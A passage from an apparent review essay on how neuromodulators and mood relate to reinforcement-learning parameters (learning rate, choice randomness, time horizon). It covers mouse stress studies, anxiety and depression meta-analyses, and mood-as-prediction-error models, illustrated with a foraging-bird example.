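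Harkin (2025), in *A prospective code for value in the serotonin system*, tries to explain the various responses with a single account. In this account, serotonin neurons signal V, the reward an animal can expect from its present state, but with extra weight on changes in V. If the bird flies from a state worth 1 to one worth 4, the signal jumps, then settles below its peak but above its starting level. An experimenter who examined only the first moments after a change would see what looked like a surprise detector, while one who watched for longer would see what looked like a value signal.

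If serotonin carries V, it doesn't carry γ, though the two are closely related. A higher γ raises the value of any state with rewards ahead, and artificially raising V could make waiting seem worthwhile without changing γ. The account still needs better evidence at slow timescales. In *Extracting Value Coding Features from Individual Serotonin Neurons*, activity between trials reflected reward history over about 100 trials on average, or roughly 10 to 20 minutes. But only a few neurons clearly carried value, and reviewers stressed how hard it was to separate value from thirst, which falls as a mouse drinks.

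Slow changes like these are the serotonin evidence closest to mood. Cohen, Amoroso and Uchida (2015), in *Serotonergic neurons signal reward and punishment on multiple timescales*, found that many serotonin neurons in mice shifted their background firing over minutes as blocks of rewards gave way to blocks of punishments. Priestley, Chiew and colleagues (2025), in *Dorsal raphe nucleus controls motivation-state transitions in monkeys*, saw distinctive activity in the dorsal raphe nucleus when monkeys moved from a highly motivated state to a less motivated one as rewards became scarce. The team also disrupted the nucleus and concluded that it helps cause these transitions.

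The latest human evidence also supports this. In *Activity in human dorsal raphe nucleus signals changes in behavioural policy*, Priestley, Mahmoodi and colleagues (2026) gave people a foraging-like task in which they could pursue or reject each opportunity. People changed their policy with the average value of the opportunities, much as a bird should skip a poor bush in a rich wood but accept it in a bare one. The dorsal raphe, a major source of serotonin, was the only neuromodulatory nucleus whose activity signalled these changes. This links serotonin to the average richness of the surroundings, which another theory had assigned to the background level of dopamine.

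### Noradrenaline and acetylcholine

Gary Aston-Jones and Jonathan Cohen's adaptive gain theory, published in 2005, makes noradrenaline's effect on β depend on how the locus coeruleus fires. Gain is the steepness of a neuron's response to its input. With high gain, a small difference in input produces a large difference in output. For two options a and b, the softmax rule reduces to

P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q(a) − Q(b))))

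and β is the steepness of this curve, so it acts as a gain on the difference between the two values.

According to the theory, the locus coeruleus fires in bursts tied to decisions as long as a task is rewarding. The bursts raise gain at the moment the animal responds, which favours the action it is already inclined to take. When the task stops being rewarding, background firing rises and the bursts shrink. This raises gain all the time and for everything, so the animal becomes easier to distract and more likely to try something else. The total amount of noradrenaline alone would not determine β, because its timing also matters.

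Angela Yu and Peter Dayan also published a theory in 2005. As OIST summarises it, acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty and noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty. If a bird knows that it finds berries on a bush on only half of its visits, an empty visit is expected noise. But a run of empty visits because the bush has died is a sign that the bird's picture of the place is out of date.

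The bird has to use the two kinds of uncertainty together. At a bush that has food half the time, the chance of five empty visits in a row by luck alone is 1 in 32. At a bush that has food 95% of the time, it is about 1 in 3 million. The bird can recognise a change only if it knows how noisy the bush normally is. It should learn slowly from outcomes it knows to be noisy and quickly when the situation may have changed, so α would depend on both kinds of uncertainty and could not be assigned to one chemical alone. The theory is precise enough that engineers later built an artificial agent based on it.

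Cook, Swart and colleagues (2019), in *Catecholaminergic modulation of meta-learning*, gave 102 people 20 milligrams of methylphenidate on one day and a placebo on another. Methylphenidate, a stimulant best known as Ritalin, slows the removal of dopamine and noradrenaline after their release. Participants repeatedly chose between a blue and a green box. The odds of winning stayed the same for 50 to 60 trials in stable phases and changed every 10 to 30 trials in volatile phases.

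| Estimated setting | Placebo | Methylphenidate |
|---|---|---|
| α in stable phases | 0.331 | 0.299 |
| α in volatile phases | 0.329 | 0.353 |
| β | 3.09 | 3.35 |

On placebo, people learned at the same rate in stable and volatile phases, but on the drug they learned faster in volatile ones, as a good learner should. The drug did not significantly change β. On every trial the participants also saw advice about which box to choose, and had to infer from the outcomes how reliable it was. The drug had no significant effect on how fast they learned this, although theory had suggested it would.

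This is some of the best human evidence for metalearning in Doya's general sense, since the drug changed how people adapted a setting rather than simply raising or lowering it. But it fits his list badly, because the drug acts on the chemicals he assigned to δ and β, yet it changed how people adjusted the learning rate, α. The benefit was also modest. People chose correctly on 69% of trials with or without the drug, and even on the drug their learning rates stayed well above the best values for the task, which were about 0.16 in stable phases and 0.21 in volatile ones.

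In *Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance*, Kirschner, Molla and colleagues (2025) gave 94 people 20 milligrams of methamphetamine, which also raises dopamine and noradrenaline. Participants decided whether to gamble on each of several pictures, whose odds reversed every 30 to 35 trials. The researchers estimated how much a surprising outcome raised a person's learning rate. This estimate fell from 0.30 on placebo to 0.24 on the drug, and β again did not change.

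A drug improved the adjustment of α in one study and weakened the response to surprise in another, but it appears to have reduced the same error in both. People on placebo were learning too fast when they should have ignored noise. In the methamphetamine study, the improvement came mainly from people who had done poorly in an earlier session without any drug. Late in learning, with the less predictable pictures, their accuracy rose from 69% to 74%. Kirschner and colleagues suggest that these people had mistaken noise for real change, which is a confusion of Yu and Dayan's two kinds of uncertainty. They based this on simulations and did not fit the simulated model to the participants' choices. The evidence that the drug affected the shift in learning rates differently in good and poor performers was also marginal.

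Neither study can separate dopamine from noradrenaline. Cook and colleagues cite other work linking noradrenaline to learning about changes in the environment and dopamine to movement control. They also note that people's learning rates correlate with pupil size, an indirect measure of locus coeruleus activity. Present evidence links noradrenaline to α at least as strongly as to β. The two null results for β do not rule out Doya's assignment, since a drug that strengthens both bursts and background levels could push β in opposite directions at once.

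Neither drug targets acetylcholine. OIST cites research showing that acetylcholine helps animals learn from new sensory inputs, which loosely fits Doya's assignment. But in the learning rule, α controls only the updating of expected reward, which is a different process from learning to distinguish a new sight or sound.

### Why one chemical does not match one setting

Several chemicals thus affect α, and dopamine and serotonin are both linked to value, time and learning speed. This is partly because a neuromodulator's effect depends on the receptors it binds to, and serotonin alone has at least 14 receptor types (*Neural signaling mechanisms in depression*, 2026).

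Dopamine can have opposite effects in two brain regions. According to *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions*, dopamine bursts in the striatum act mainly on D1 receptors and the background level acts mainly on D2 receptors, while the reverse is true in the prefrontal cortex. The effect of D1 there also follows an inverted U, so too little or too much dopamine impairs function. The same dose could therefore help one person and harm another, and the average across people might show no effect. This may be why methamphetamine helped mainly the weaker performers, although Kirschner and colleagues did not measure participants' dopamine.

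Serotonin's effect on patience also varies by brain area. Miyazaki, Miyazaki and colleagues (2020), in *Serotonergic projections to the orbitofrontal and medial prefrontal cortices differentially modulate waiting*, stimulated the ends of serotonin fibres in three areas. Stimulation in the orbitofrontal cortex prolonged waiting almost as much as stimulating the dorsal raphe itself. In the medial prefrontal cortex it prolonged waiting only when the timing of the reward was uncertain, and in the nucleus accumbens it did not prolong waiting. The accumbens is part of the circuit that produces δ, so we would expect an effect there if serotonin set the γ in the formula for δ.

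*Serotonergic control of valence processing in amygdalo- striaterminalis circuits* (2026) found a similar split in two connected regions involved in emotion, the central amygdala and the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis. While a stimulus was present, activating serotonin fibres in the bed nucleus made neural responses to good and bad stimuli more distinct in both regions, whereas activating them in the central amygdala made those responses less distinct in both.

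These results count against a uniform broadcast, in which one level of a chemical sets one value of α or γ throughout the brain. They are compatible with a weaker version, in which the same signal reaches many regions but changes a different setting in each, or the same setting by different amounts, depending on the local receptors. Stimulating fibres in one area shows how that area responds to serotonin, but not whether the brain ever releases serotonin there alone. The selective projections that anatomists have found make such local release plausible.

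The original list is defensible as a first approximation. It gave experimenters definite predictions to test, which led to the Miyazaki experiments. Its claim about serotonin was also roughly right in one respect, since less serotonin tends to make people and animals favour sooner rewards. Assigning one function to each of four chemicals may also be a sensible starting point for building a robot.

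An approximation also has to get the main effects right, and the list does this less well. Someone who used it to predict methylphenidate's effects would have looked for a change in β and missed the change in how people adjust α. There is much better evidence for the broader claim that neuromodulators help animals adapt their learning to the situation than for the assignment of one setting to each chemical.

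The overlap may even be an advantage for Doya's view of emotion. An emotion changes many processes at once, and a chemical that affects patience, learning speed and the estimate of value could produce such a change from a single event. If each chemical controlled only one parameter, the brain would need another mechanism to coordinate the four chemicals.

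## Whether stress, anxiety and depression change the same settings in animals and people

If an emotion or mood consists of a change in a learner's settings, then frightened mice, anxious people and depressed patients should each learn or choose as if α, β or γ had changed. Experiments with mice do show such changes after stress, though which setting changes depends on the strain. In people the differences are small, and studies often disagree about which setting differs.

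### How researchers estimate the settings from behaviour

Researchers cannot measure α or β directly in an animal, so they run the learning rule on a computer with many candidate settings and keep those most likely to have produced the animal's choices.

Suppose the bird knows two bushes, A and B, and values both at 0. It visits A and finds a berry, visits A again and finds nothing, then switches to B. The first choice has a probability of 0.5 under any settings. With β at 2 and α at 0.9, the berry raises A's value to 0.9, so the second visit to A has a probability of 0.86. The empty visit cuts the value to 0.09, so the switch to B has a probability of 0.46. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the three, 0.20. With α at 0.1, it is 0.13. These three choices slightly favour the higher α, and a few hundred could be enough to determine which value fits better.

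The second choice alone cannot separate α from β, because its probability depends only on their product. An α of 0.3 with a β of 6 also gives 0.86. The third choice separates them, because with these values the probability of switching to B is 0.22 instead of 0.46. In short experiments, researchers can therefore mistake a change in one setting for a change in the other.

Even long experiments cannot separate β from reward sensitivity, which is how much a reward is worth to the agent, because both scale the values in the softmax rule. If a bird with a β of 4 comes to enjoy berries half as much, it chooses exactly like a bird with a β of 2 that enjoys them fully. This is a serious problem for research on depression, because a common symptom is anhedonia, a loss of pleasure or interest. Pike and Robinson (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control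 Individuals*, note that β also reflects exploration and noise, such as lapses of concentration. Testing rewards and punishments separately can help narrow the possibilities. Poor concentration should make choices about both more random, whereas a loss of pleasure should mainly affect choices about rewards.

Most of the experiments on anxious people cannot measure the time horizon, γ. They use tasks in which each choice brings its outcome at once and has no effect on later ones, so γ does not affect behaviour and collecting more data would not help.

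The learning rule may also be the wrong description. *Trait anxiety is associated with hidden state inference during aversive reversal learning* examines whether anxious people treat periods of safety and danger as two separate situations and switch between them. Someone who did this would change their behaviour abruptly after a few shocks. Fitting a model with α alone would make this look like fast learning, although the person had just recognised a situation they already knew.

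Researchers can check part of this by simulating an agent with known settings, fitting the model to its behaviour and comparing the estimated settings with the true ones. *Effects of Stress and Genotype on Meta-parameter Dynamics in Reinforcement Learning*, by Lukšys, Knüsel and colleagues, reports that the estimates of β missed the true values by about 6% of the possible range, and those of α and γ by 10 to 29%. This check shows whether the method can find the settings of an agent that learns as the model assumes, but not whether mice or people learn that way.

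### Mice under stress

The same Lausanne group ran some of the most direct tests in animals, using two inbred mouse strains, the relatively calm C57BL/6 and the more anxious DBA/2. In their first study, Lukšys and colleagues put 24 mice of each strain through two tasks. In one, a mouse had to poke its nose into a lit hole to get a food pellet, and leave the holes alone when the lights were off. In the other, it had to swim to a platform hidden just below the surface of a pool. The stressors included extra hunger, cold water and half an hour on a raised platform. For some mice, the rewards or the hidden platform's position also became unpredictable.

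Because a mouse in a box produces a stream of movements rather than a list of separate choices, the group summarised each session with measures such as response time and nose-poke length. They then searched for settings that gave a simulated mouse similar scores.

Calm mice had a higher β after time on the raised platform and when they swam in cold water, but anxious mice did not. The two results agree only loosely, because β in the pool task was the probability of taking the best-looking action, not the β of the softmax rule. Unpredictability raised γ in both tasks. Doya's later reasoning would suggest the opposite, since an animal that cannot predict far ahead should shorten its horizon. Lukšys and colleagues thought the rise made sense, arguing that an animal should not concentrate on immediate results when the link between task and reward becomes unclear.

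*Stress, genotype and norepinephrine in the prediction of mouse behavior* (Luksys, Gerstner and Sandi, 2009) describes a larger experiment with 32 mice of each strain and a box with a single hole. Half of the mice spent 30 minutes on a small platform 90 centimetres above the ground before each of eight daily training sessions. The table shows the main changes during training and differences between more and less anxious mice of the same strain.

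| Comparison | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress in the calm strain | slightly lower | higher | no change reported |
| Stress in the anxious strain | slightly lower | no change | lower |
| More anxious individuals in either strain | no change reported | higher | lower |

A high β with a low γ would make an animal consistently pursue quick rewards. The bird that mostly prefers the distant tree when γ is 0.9 and β is 1 would choose the near bush on 97% of its trips if γ were 0.8 and β were 5. Luksys and colleagues suggest that this combination explains why moderate stress can improve performance while severe stress harms it. In their account, a rise in β helps an animal use what it knows, until a falling γ makes it pursue the wrong goal. However, neither strain showed both changes when stressed, and the combination appeared only in the comparison between individuals.

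Mice that had just been on the raised platform behaved differently in the box, even though the platform had nothing to do with food, holes or lights. This is good evidence for Doya's view, because it suggests that one event put the animals into a state that carried over into an unrelated activity. If they had adjusted their settings only to suit the current task, the platform should have made no difference.

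The effect also depended on when the mice were stressed. After a 26-day break, the mice trained for five more days. Calm mice stressed in the first phase now had a lower β than the others, while calm mice stressed during those five days had a higher one. Lowering noradrenaline with drugs reduced β in the anxious strain, which is consistent with Doya's list, but it also raised γ in most groups, and Doya assigns γ to serotonin.

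The fitted parameters may not measure what their names suggest. DBA/2 mice made shorter nose pokes and left more pellets uneaten. In the model, the chance of picking up a pellet rises over five half-second steps, so a mouse with a low γ gains little from staying. A pellet four steps ahead keeps 66% of its value when γ is 0.9 but only 6% when it is 0.5. A mouse that was afraid of the hole would also leave early, and because the model has no term for that fear, the fit could give the mouse a low γ even if it wasn't impatient.

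The statistics also make the results look more certain than they are. To steady the estimates, Luksys and colleagues fitted the model to overlapping pairs of mice and kept the five best fits for each pair on each day. The test for lower γ in stressed DBA/2 mice therefore had about 1,900 data points, although only 32 mice took part. The group did find consistent effects when it divided the mice in other ways. But in *Stress, noradrenaline, and realistic prediction of mouse behaviour using reinforcement learning*, an earlier report by Luksys, Sandi and Gerstner on an experiment with the same design, the effect of stress on γ was not significant in the daily estimates. It became significant only after a neural network removed variation that the known factors could not explain, even though a significance test should compare the effect with that variation.

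In the 2009 study, a regression that included strain, stress, hunger, drugs, temperament and past performance explained only 21% of the variation between individual daily estimates of β, 21% for γ and 2% for the learning rate, α. Knowing that a mouse is stressed therefore gives some information about its β and γ, but almost none about its α.

### Anxious people in a changing world

Most work on people has focused on α. Browning, Behrens and colleagues (2015), in *Anxious individuals have difficulty learning the causal statistics of aversive environments*, tested whether anxious people change it when they should. Participants repeatedly chose between two shapes, one of which would deliver an electric shock on that trial. A number inside each shape showed how strong its shock would be, but people had to learn from experience which shape was more likely to deliver one. In the stable block, the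 same shape was the one that would deliver the shock on 75% of trials. In the volatile block, one shape had an 80% chance and the other 20%, and they swapped roles every 20 trials.

On average, the 30 people with usable data raised α in the volatile block, as a good learner should. The increase was smaller in people with higher trait anxiety, a general tendency to be anxious (correlation −0.42). The least anxious people adjusted α about as much as a mathematically ideal learner.

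Anxiety was not associated with a different overall α or a different β. Suppose a calm bird uses an α of 0.1 in a stable wood and 0.3 in a changing one, while an anxious bird uses 0.2 in both. The anxious bird overreacts to bad luck in the stable wood and is slow to notice real change in the changing one. An experimenter who compared only their average learning rates would find no difference, because the birds differ in how they adjust α. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* (Bruckner, Heekeren and Nassar, 2025) applies the same idea to psychiatric disorders more widely, proposing that many learning problems may come from misjudging how much to learn rather than from an inability to learn.

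With only 30 people, though, a correlation of −0.42 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.07 to −0.68. *Impaired adaptation of learning to contingency volatility in internalizing psychopathology* (Gagne, Zika and colleagues, 2020) replicated the result in 86 people tested in a laboratory, including patients with major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, and in 147 people tested online. Sonia Bishop was an author of both this study and Browning's, so the replication was not fully independent.

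The team used questionnaires to separate symptoms that anxiety and depression share from those specific to each. People with more of the shared symptoms adjusted α less in both samples, whether the outcomes were shocks, gains or losses of money. Neither anxiety-specific nor depression-specific symptoms had this effect. The difference arose mainly after better-than-expected outcomes. People with few symptoms learned more from these outcomes in the volatile block, but people with many symptoms did not. The evidence was weaker in the online sample, where the plausible range for the effect only just excluded zero. No relationship between symptoms and any other setting, including β, appeared in both samples.

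A more recent attempt, McCoy and Lawson's *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity* (2025), had less success. It varied volatility and noise separately, which Browning's task had not done. Participants looked for a coin under one of two cups. The better cup changed three or seven times in a block of 135 trials, and it held the coin either 75% or 65% of the time. According to one theory, anxious people mistake noise for real change, so they should learn faster when outcomes merely become noisier.

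In the first experiment, with 80 people, anxious participants did switch cups more often after a loss when noise increased. They also had a higher β in three of the four conditions and tended to choose more accurately. The second experiment, with 152 people, reproduced none of these relationships. Instead, the more anxious half learned faster from wins when both noise and volatility were high. The first experiment did not reproduce Browning's result. In the second, the less anxious half raised their learning rate for losses when volatility rose under low noise, and the more anxious half showed no such change. This pattern is in the same direction as Browning's result, but a clear change in only one group is weaker evidence than a direct difference between the groups.

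Unlike in Browning's experiment, nobody received shocks, and even the calmer blocks contained several reversals, so participants never experienced a stable environment. The second sample was also older and less anxious on average than the first. These differences may explain the mismatch, but if the effect depends on all of these details, it is a poor candidate for a general signature of anxiety.

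Other studies add to the disagreement. In *A computational account of threat-related attentional bias*, no learning setting predicted trait anxiety, but people who felt more anxious at the time updated their expectations more after a trial without a shock. *Associations between aversive learning processes and transdiagnostic psychiatric symptoms* reports that people with more physical symptoms of anxiety tended to overestimate how likely they were to be safe. This is the opposite of what most people would expect, and the effects were small.

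### Patients with mood and anxiety disorders

Pike and Robinson combined 27 studies that compared patients with healthy people, with 3,085 participants in total, including 1,242 patients. Many of the studies estimated separate learning rates (α) for rewards and punishments, so their models could describe someone who learns quickly from bad outcomes but slowly from good ones.

No setting appeared in all 27 studies, and the tasks differed, so Pike and Robinson analysed the data in two ways. First, they pooled the published estimates of each setting, which is the conventional method. Second, they used each participant's fitted settings to simulate that person's choices in five standard tasks, then fitted a common set of models to the simulated choices. The table gives the difference between patients and controls in standard deviations, with positive numbers where patients had the higher value.

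| Setting | Conventional analysis (95% interval) | Simulation analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Single α | 0.196 (−0.044 to 0.437) | 0.041 |
| α for rewards | −0.152 (−0.310 to 0.006) | −0.021 |
| α for punishments | −0.037 (−0.306 to 0.232) | 0.107 |
| β | −0.215 (−0.354 to −0.077) | 0.003 |

The only clear difference in the conventional analysis is that patients have a lower β. That difference disappears in the simulation analysis, where the largest difference is that patients learn more from punishments. Pike and Robinson prefer the simulation result, and suggest that therapists might help patients to pause before changing their behaviour after something bad happens.

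That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The interval for the punishment result is narrow (0.107 to 0.108) because it is based on millions of simulated choices, which add no patients to the sample. The method also recovered differences in outcome sensitivity poorly, so finding no change in β is not strong evidence against one. However, Pike and Robinson's tests suggest that the simulation method generally underestimates effects, so the true difference in punishment learning could be larger than 0.107.

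All of these differences are too small to show whether an individual is depressed. If the values in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a difference of 0.107 means a randomly chosen patient has a higher punishment learning rate than a randomly chosen control 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For β, a difference of 0.215 means the control has the higher value 56% of the time.

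### Whether each state has its own profile

If Doya's idea explains particular emotions, then fear, anxiety and low mood should each go with a recognisable combination of settings. The evidence for this is weak. Gagne and colleagues found an effect that followed the symptoms anxiety and depression share, which counts against separate profiles for the two. Pike and Robinson's main comparison pools mood and anxiety disorders, so it cannot distinguish between them. They also do not report in detail on γ, the setting that differed most clearly between calm and anxious mice.

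The mouse results are more encouraging, but the same half hour on a platform raised β in one strain and lowered γ in the other. The effect of stress may depend on how stressed the animal already is. If DBA/2 mice are already tense, more stress may push them past the point where it makes their choices less random. This explanation is plausible, but it means that an emotion would not correspond to particular values of α, β and γ, or even to a fixed direction of change.

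Much of the human research also does not test the theory, because it studies trait anxiety or diagnoses. These describe a person over months or years, while an emotion comes and goes within minutes or hours. A participant with high trait anxiety may not be anxious during the experiment. Studies of stress come closer to testing the theory. In *Anxiety associated with perceived uncontrollable stress enhances expectations of environmental volatility*, Guitart-Masip, Walsh and colleagues (2023) link anxiety under stress that felt uncontrollable with expecting a more changeable world and with poorer learning about rewards. Such an expectation would be a reason to raise α, and it is part of the process that chooses α's value.

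Doya identified emotion with the system that adjusts the settings, and the findings on adjustment fit that idea better than fixed profiles do. A fault in that system could leave the average α unaffected but make α respond poorly to change. But the correlations do not show whether poor adjustment or anxiety comes first. Poor adjustment might make the world seem unpredictable and so cause anxiety, or worry might take up the attention that good adjustment needs.

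A direct test would follow the same people through calm, anxious and low periods, using tasks with delayed rewards so that γ could be estimated along with α and β. The same combination of values should recur each time a person returns to the same state. Pike and Robinson cite evidence that fitted settings may not be stable within a person over time or across tasks, so researchers would first have to show that the estimates are stable when the person's mood has not changed.

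## Mood as a running record of whether things go better than expected

Moods can shift within an hour, and some researchers track these shifts while people play for small sums of money. They model mood as a running average of recent prediction errors. In the main version of this theory, mood makes later rewards seem larger or smaller than they are but does not change α, β or γ.

### Why a bird might need a mood

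After heavy rain, every tree in a valley may bear more fruit. A bird that learns about each tree separately has to visit them all to update its estimates. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) proposes that mood speeds up this learning. Several good surprises in a row improve the bird's mood, which makes the next fruit seem better, so the bird raises its estimates faster.

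Suppose the bird expects 2 berries from each of three trees, but rain has raised each tree's yield to 4. Its learning rate is 0.1. After each tree, its mood moves halfway towards the difference between the actual and expected number of berries, and it adds its mood to the next reward. At the first tree the difference is 2, so the estimate rises to 2.2 and mood rises from 0 to 1. At the second tree, the bird treats 4 berries as 5, so the estimate rises to 2.3 and mood rises to 1.5. At the third, it treats 4 berries as 5.5, so the estimate rises to 2.35. Without mood, all three estimates would be 2.2.

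An ideal learner would raise all three estimates after the first visit, but it would need to know which trees depend on the same rain. Using mood instead requires tracking only one extra number, but it makes the bird generalise even when it shouldn't. If only the first tree had improved, the second tree's two berries would seem like three, and the bird would overrate that tree.

The same mechanism helps when rewards change steadily. Early fruit may mean that spring is coming and more fruit will follow, so a bird that exaggerates each improvement will keep up better with the rising supply. Eldar and colleagues therefore say that mood represents momentum. It reflects whether rewards are rising or falling, and it should return to neutral once expectations have caught up. They point out that people's happiness tends to return to its usual level even after a lottery win.

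### The equations, and how they produce mood swings

An earlier model, by Eldar and Niv (2015), in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, multiplies the reward instead of adding to it. Each trip in this model is a single step, so γ does not appear. On every trip the agent makes four calculations:

1. Perceived reward = r·f^m, where r is the real reward, m is mood and f is the strength of the mood bias.
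2. δ = r·f^m − v, where v is the reward the agent expects.
3. h ← h + η(δ − h), so h is a running average of recent errors, and η sets how fast it moves. Mood is then m = tanh(h), a function that keeps m between −1 and 1.
4. v ← v + αδ, the usual learning rule.

If f is 1, mood does not change how large rewards seem. If f is above 1, rewards seem larger in a good mood and smaller in a bad one. If f is below 1, the effect reverses, as it might for someone who has just won the lottery and hardly notices a coin on the pavement.

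If a tree always has ten berries and f is 1.2, the perceived reward is 10 × 1.2^0.5, or 10.95, when mood is 0.5, and 9.13 when mood is −0.5. A bird that expects ten berries is therefore pleased in the first case and disappointed in the second, although it gets ten both times.

These small distortions can build on each other. Suppose the bird starts with no expectations and a neutral mood, and both α and η are 0.1, as in Eldar and Niv's simulation. Following the equations from visit to visit gives:

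| After visit | Expected reward | Mood | Ten berries now seem like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 10.2 | 1.00 | 12.0 |
| 36 | 11.6 | 0.76 | 11.5 |
| 46 | 11.0 | −0.09 | 9.8 |
| 69 | 9.2 | −0.44 | 9.2 |

The early surprises put the bird in a good mood, so it comes to expect more than ten berries. As its mood fades, ten berries become a disappointment, which pushes its mood below zero. It then learns to expect too little, and the pleasant surprises begin again, even though the tree never changes.

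According to Eldar and Niv's analysis, the swings continue forever if f is greater than e^((1 + α/η)/r), which here is e^0.2, or about 1.22. They describe the simulation at f = 1.2 as failing to settle, but by their formula its swings should slowly die out. The formula also shows that the bird is more stable when it learns faster relative to how fast its mood changes, because its expectations catch up sooner.

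The threshold also depends on the units of reward. If the same meal counts as 1 instead of 10, f has to exceed 7.4 to produce permanent swings. We can therefore infer little about someone's stability from a fitted value of f unless we also know the scale of the rewards and the two learning speeds.

In the 2015 model, mood responds to errors in perceived reward, so a good mood directly strengthens itself. The equations Eldar and colleagues published in 2016 use errors in the actual reward instead. With both learning rates at 0.1, that version settles down unless the bias is very large, which makes it a safer aid to learning but a weaker explanation of mood swings.

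Low mood can also come from learning faster from good surprises than from bad ones. Suppose a bush yields nothing or four berries with equal odds, and the bird learns at a rate of 0.2 from good surprises but only 0.1 from bad ones. Its estimate will hover around 2.67, although the true average is 2, so it will keep being disappointed by an average of 0.67 berries per visit. Eldar and colleagues suggest that something like this could contribute to depression.

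### Happiness during a gambling game

The first half of the theory, that mood follows prediction errors, has support from a large study by Rutledge and colleagues, published in 2014. As Eldar and colleagues describe it, people chose between a certain payment and a gamble, and after every two or three choices they rated how happy they were. The model of their ratings is

happiness = w₀ + w₁ΣλᵏCR + w₂ΣλᵏEV + w₃ΣλᵏRPE

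where each sum runs over past choices and k is the number of trials since each one. CR is a certain payment the person chose, EV is the average payoff of a gamble they chose, and RPE is the difference between the gamble's result and that average. The weights w fix how much each matters. The forgetting factor λ, between 0 and 1, makes older events count for less.

Getting 10 from a gamble between 0 and 10 gives an RPE of +5, while getting 10 from a gamble between 10 and 20 gives −5, so in the model the same payment can please in one case and disappoint in the other. Happiness depended more on RPEs than on a person's total earnings, both in the laboratory and among 18,420 people who played on their phones. Activity in the ventral striatum, which receives dopamine, also correlated with RPEs and with later happiness ratings.

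### Wheel-of-fortune experiments

The second half of the theory, that mood changes how people perceive rewards, is harder to test. Eldar and Niv had 56 people learn which slot machines were most likely to pay 25 cents. Between the first and second games, participants watched a wheel of fortune that gave half of them $7 and took $7 from the rest. On a scale from −5 to 5, the winners' mood rose by 0.38 on average and the losers' fell by 0.97.

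At the end, participants chose between machines they had met before the draw and machines they had met after it, which had paid out equally often. They did not see the results of these choices, so they had to rely on what they had learned. Among people who scored high on a questionnaire about unstable mood, those who had won the draw preferred the later machines, and those who had lost preferred the earlier ones. People with low scores showed no such bias. The striatum's response to the small rewards changed in the same way.

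Participants' estimates of how often each machine paid were unbiased, which suggests that the draw changed how good a win seemed rather than how common wins seemed. But the evidence is fairly weak. The effect on choices was at the usual threshold of significance in each of two samples (p = 0.05, with 30 and 26 people). The fitted f correlated with the questionnaire at 0.30, but with a sample this size, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.52. Each person also had only one wheel draw, so nobody observed the cycle of good and bad moods that the model predicts.

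The results also fit poorly with the idea that mood exists to improve learning. If the bias is a useful adaptation, people with stable moods should have it too. The wheel also had nothing to do with the slot machines, so the experiment shows mood biasing learning where this doesn't help. A better test would use machines whose payouts rise and fall together, and check whether people with a stronger bias learn the payouts faster.

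Michely, Eldar and colleagues (2020), in *A mechanistic account of serotonin's impact on mood*, used a similar design to study antidepressants. They gave 64 healthy volunteers either citalopram, which increases serotonin signalling, or a placebo every day for a week. Participants learned which images were likely to earn them three pence. Each person had one session on the first day and another on the last, and won £7 to £9 on the wheel in one and lost a similar amount in the other.

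This time the mood bias appeared across the whole sample. Citalopram strengthened it after a win (p = 0.021) but not after a loss (p = 0.719). The drug didn't make people happier about winning, improve their learning, or change the fitted learning rate or β. In the best-fitting model, a win increased perceived reward more in the drug group. Winning also affected people's preferences for images they had learned in an earlier session and only saw again, and the drug influenced this effect too.

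Michely and colleagues think this could explain why antidepressants take weeks to work. If the drug makes rewards seem better only when someone is already in a good mood, each pleasant event would help a little more than the last, and mood would improve gradually. The explanation is attractive because it doesn't require the drug to lift mood directly. However, the volunteers were healthy and the study did not show any gradual improvement, so it supports only the first step of the explanation.

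Later results vary. In *Value-based decision-making between affective and non-affective memories*, the wheel changed people's mood until the end of the last learning block, but didn't significantly affect how often they chose the better shape. This is consistent with the theory, because a bonus that applies equally to all rewards doesn't necessarily hide which shape is best. In *What is in the feedback?*, participants whom the experimenters had made sad learned no worse than happy or neutral ones.

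The strength of the bias is also difficult to estimate from mood ratings. In *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood*, Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues (2026) simulated people with known settings and tried to recover those settings from the simulated data. With a realistic amount of noise, the true and recovered values of the mood bias correlated at less than 0.40. They also tested 163 volunteers twice, two weeks apart, and found that baseline mood and the weight of past feedback were reasonably stable. The wheel-of-fortune studies estimated the bias from choices instead, and Michely and colleagues report recovering it well. The problem is therefore most serious for clinicians who hope to measure the bias from ratings alone.

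### What else mood might track

Daniel Bennett, Guy Davidson and Yael Niv have proposed that mood is integrated advantage. The advantage of an action is its value minus the value of the state in which the agent takes it:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose a bird sits at a fork worth 3 on average, given how it usually chooses. Flying to a tree worth 4 has an advantage of +1, and flying to a bush worth 2 has an advantage of −1. In this theory, mood is a running total of these advantages, with older ones gradually fading. The theory is closely related to the momentum account, because the average prediction error after an action equals its advantage when the value estimates are correct. But it ties mood to how well the agent is choosing. The bird's mood can fall even when it gets the two berries it expected at the bush, if it then sees another bird feasting at the tree and so has reason to think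 it chose badly.

In a different theory, which Carrillo and colleagues call MAGNETO, mood follows the average reward minus the effort and time needed to get it. The momentum theory and MAGNETO predict different moods for a bird that moves from a poor wood to a rich one and stays there. Its momentum returns to zero once it expects the extra berries, but its average net reward stays high. The return of lottery winners to their usual happiness favours momentum, while a lasting improvement in mood after a lasting improvement in circumstances would favour MAGNETO.

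Researchers also disagree about which events affect mood most. Most models give recent outcomes the greatest weight, but Keren, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *The temporal representation of experience in subjective mood*, found that early ones had more influence. In their model, the expectation on each trial is the average of all earlier outcomes, and mood depends on the sum of these expectations. Early outcomes have more influence because they are included in more of these averages than recent ones are.

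This model predicted mood ratings better than the standard one in every group tested. The gain was small when outcomes were random, with a typical squared error of 0.0165 instead of 0.0171, and larger among depressed adolescents, at 0.0043 instead of 0.0072. The model still includes a separate term for recent surprises. But if a bad start keeps lowering mood after conditions have improved, mood is a poor guide to whether rewards are now rising or falling.

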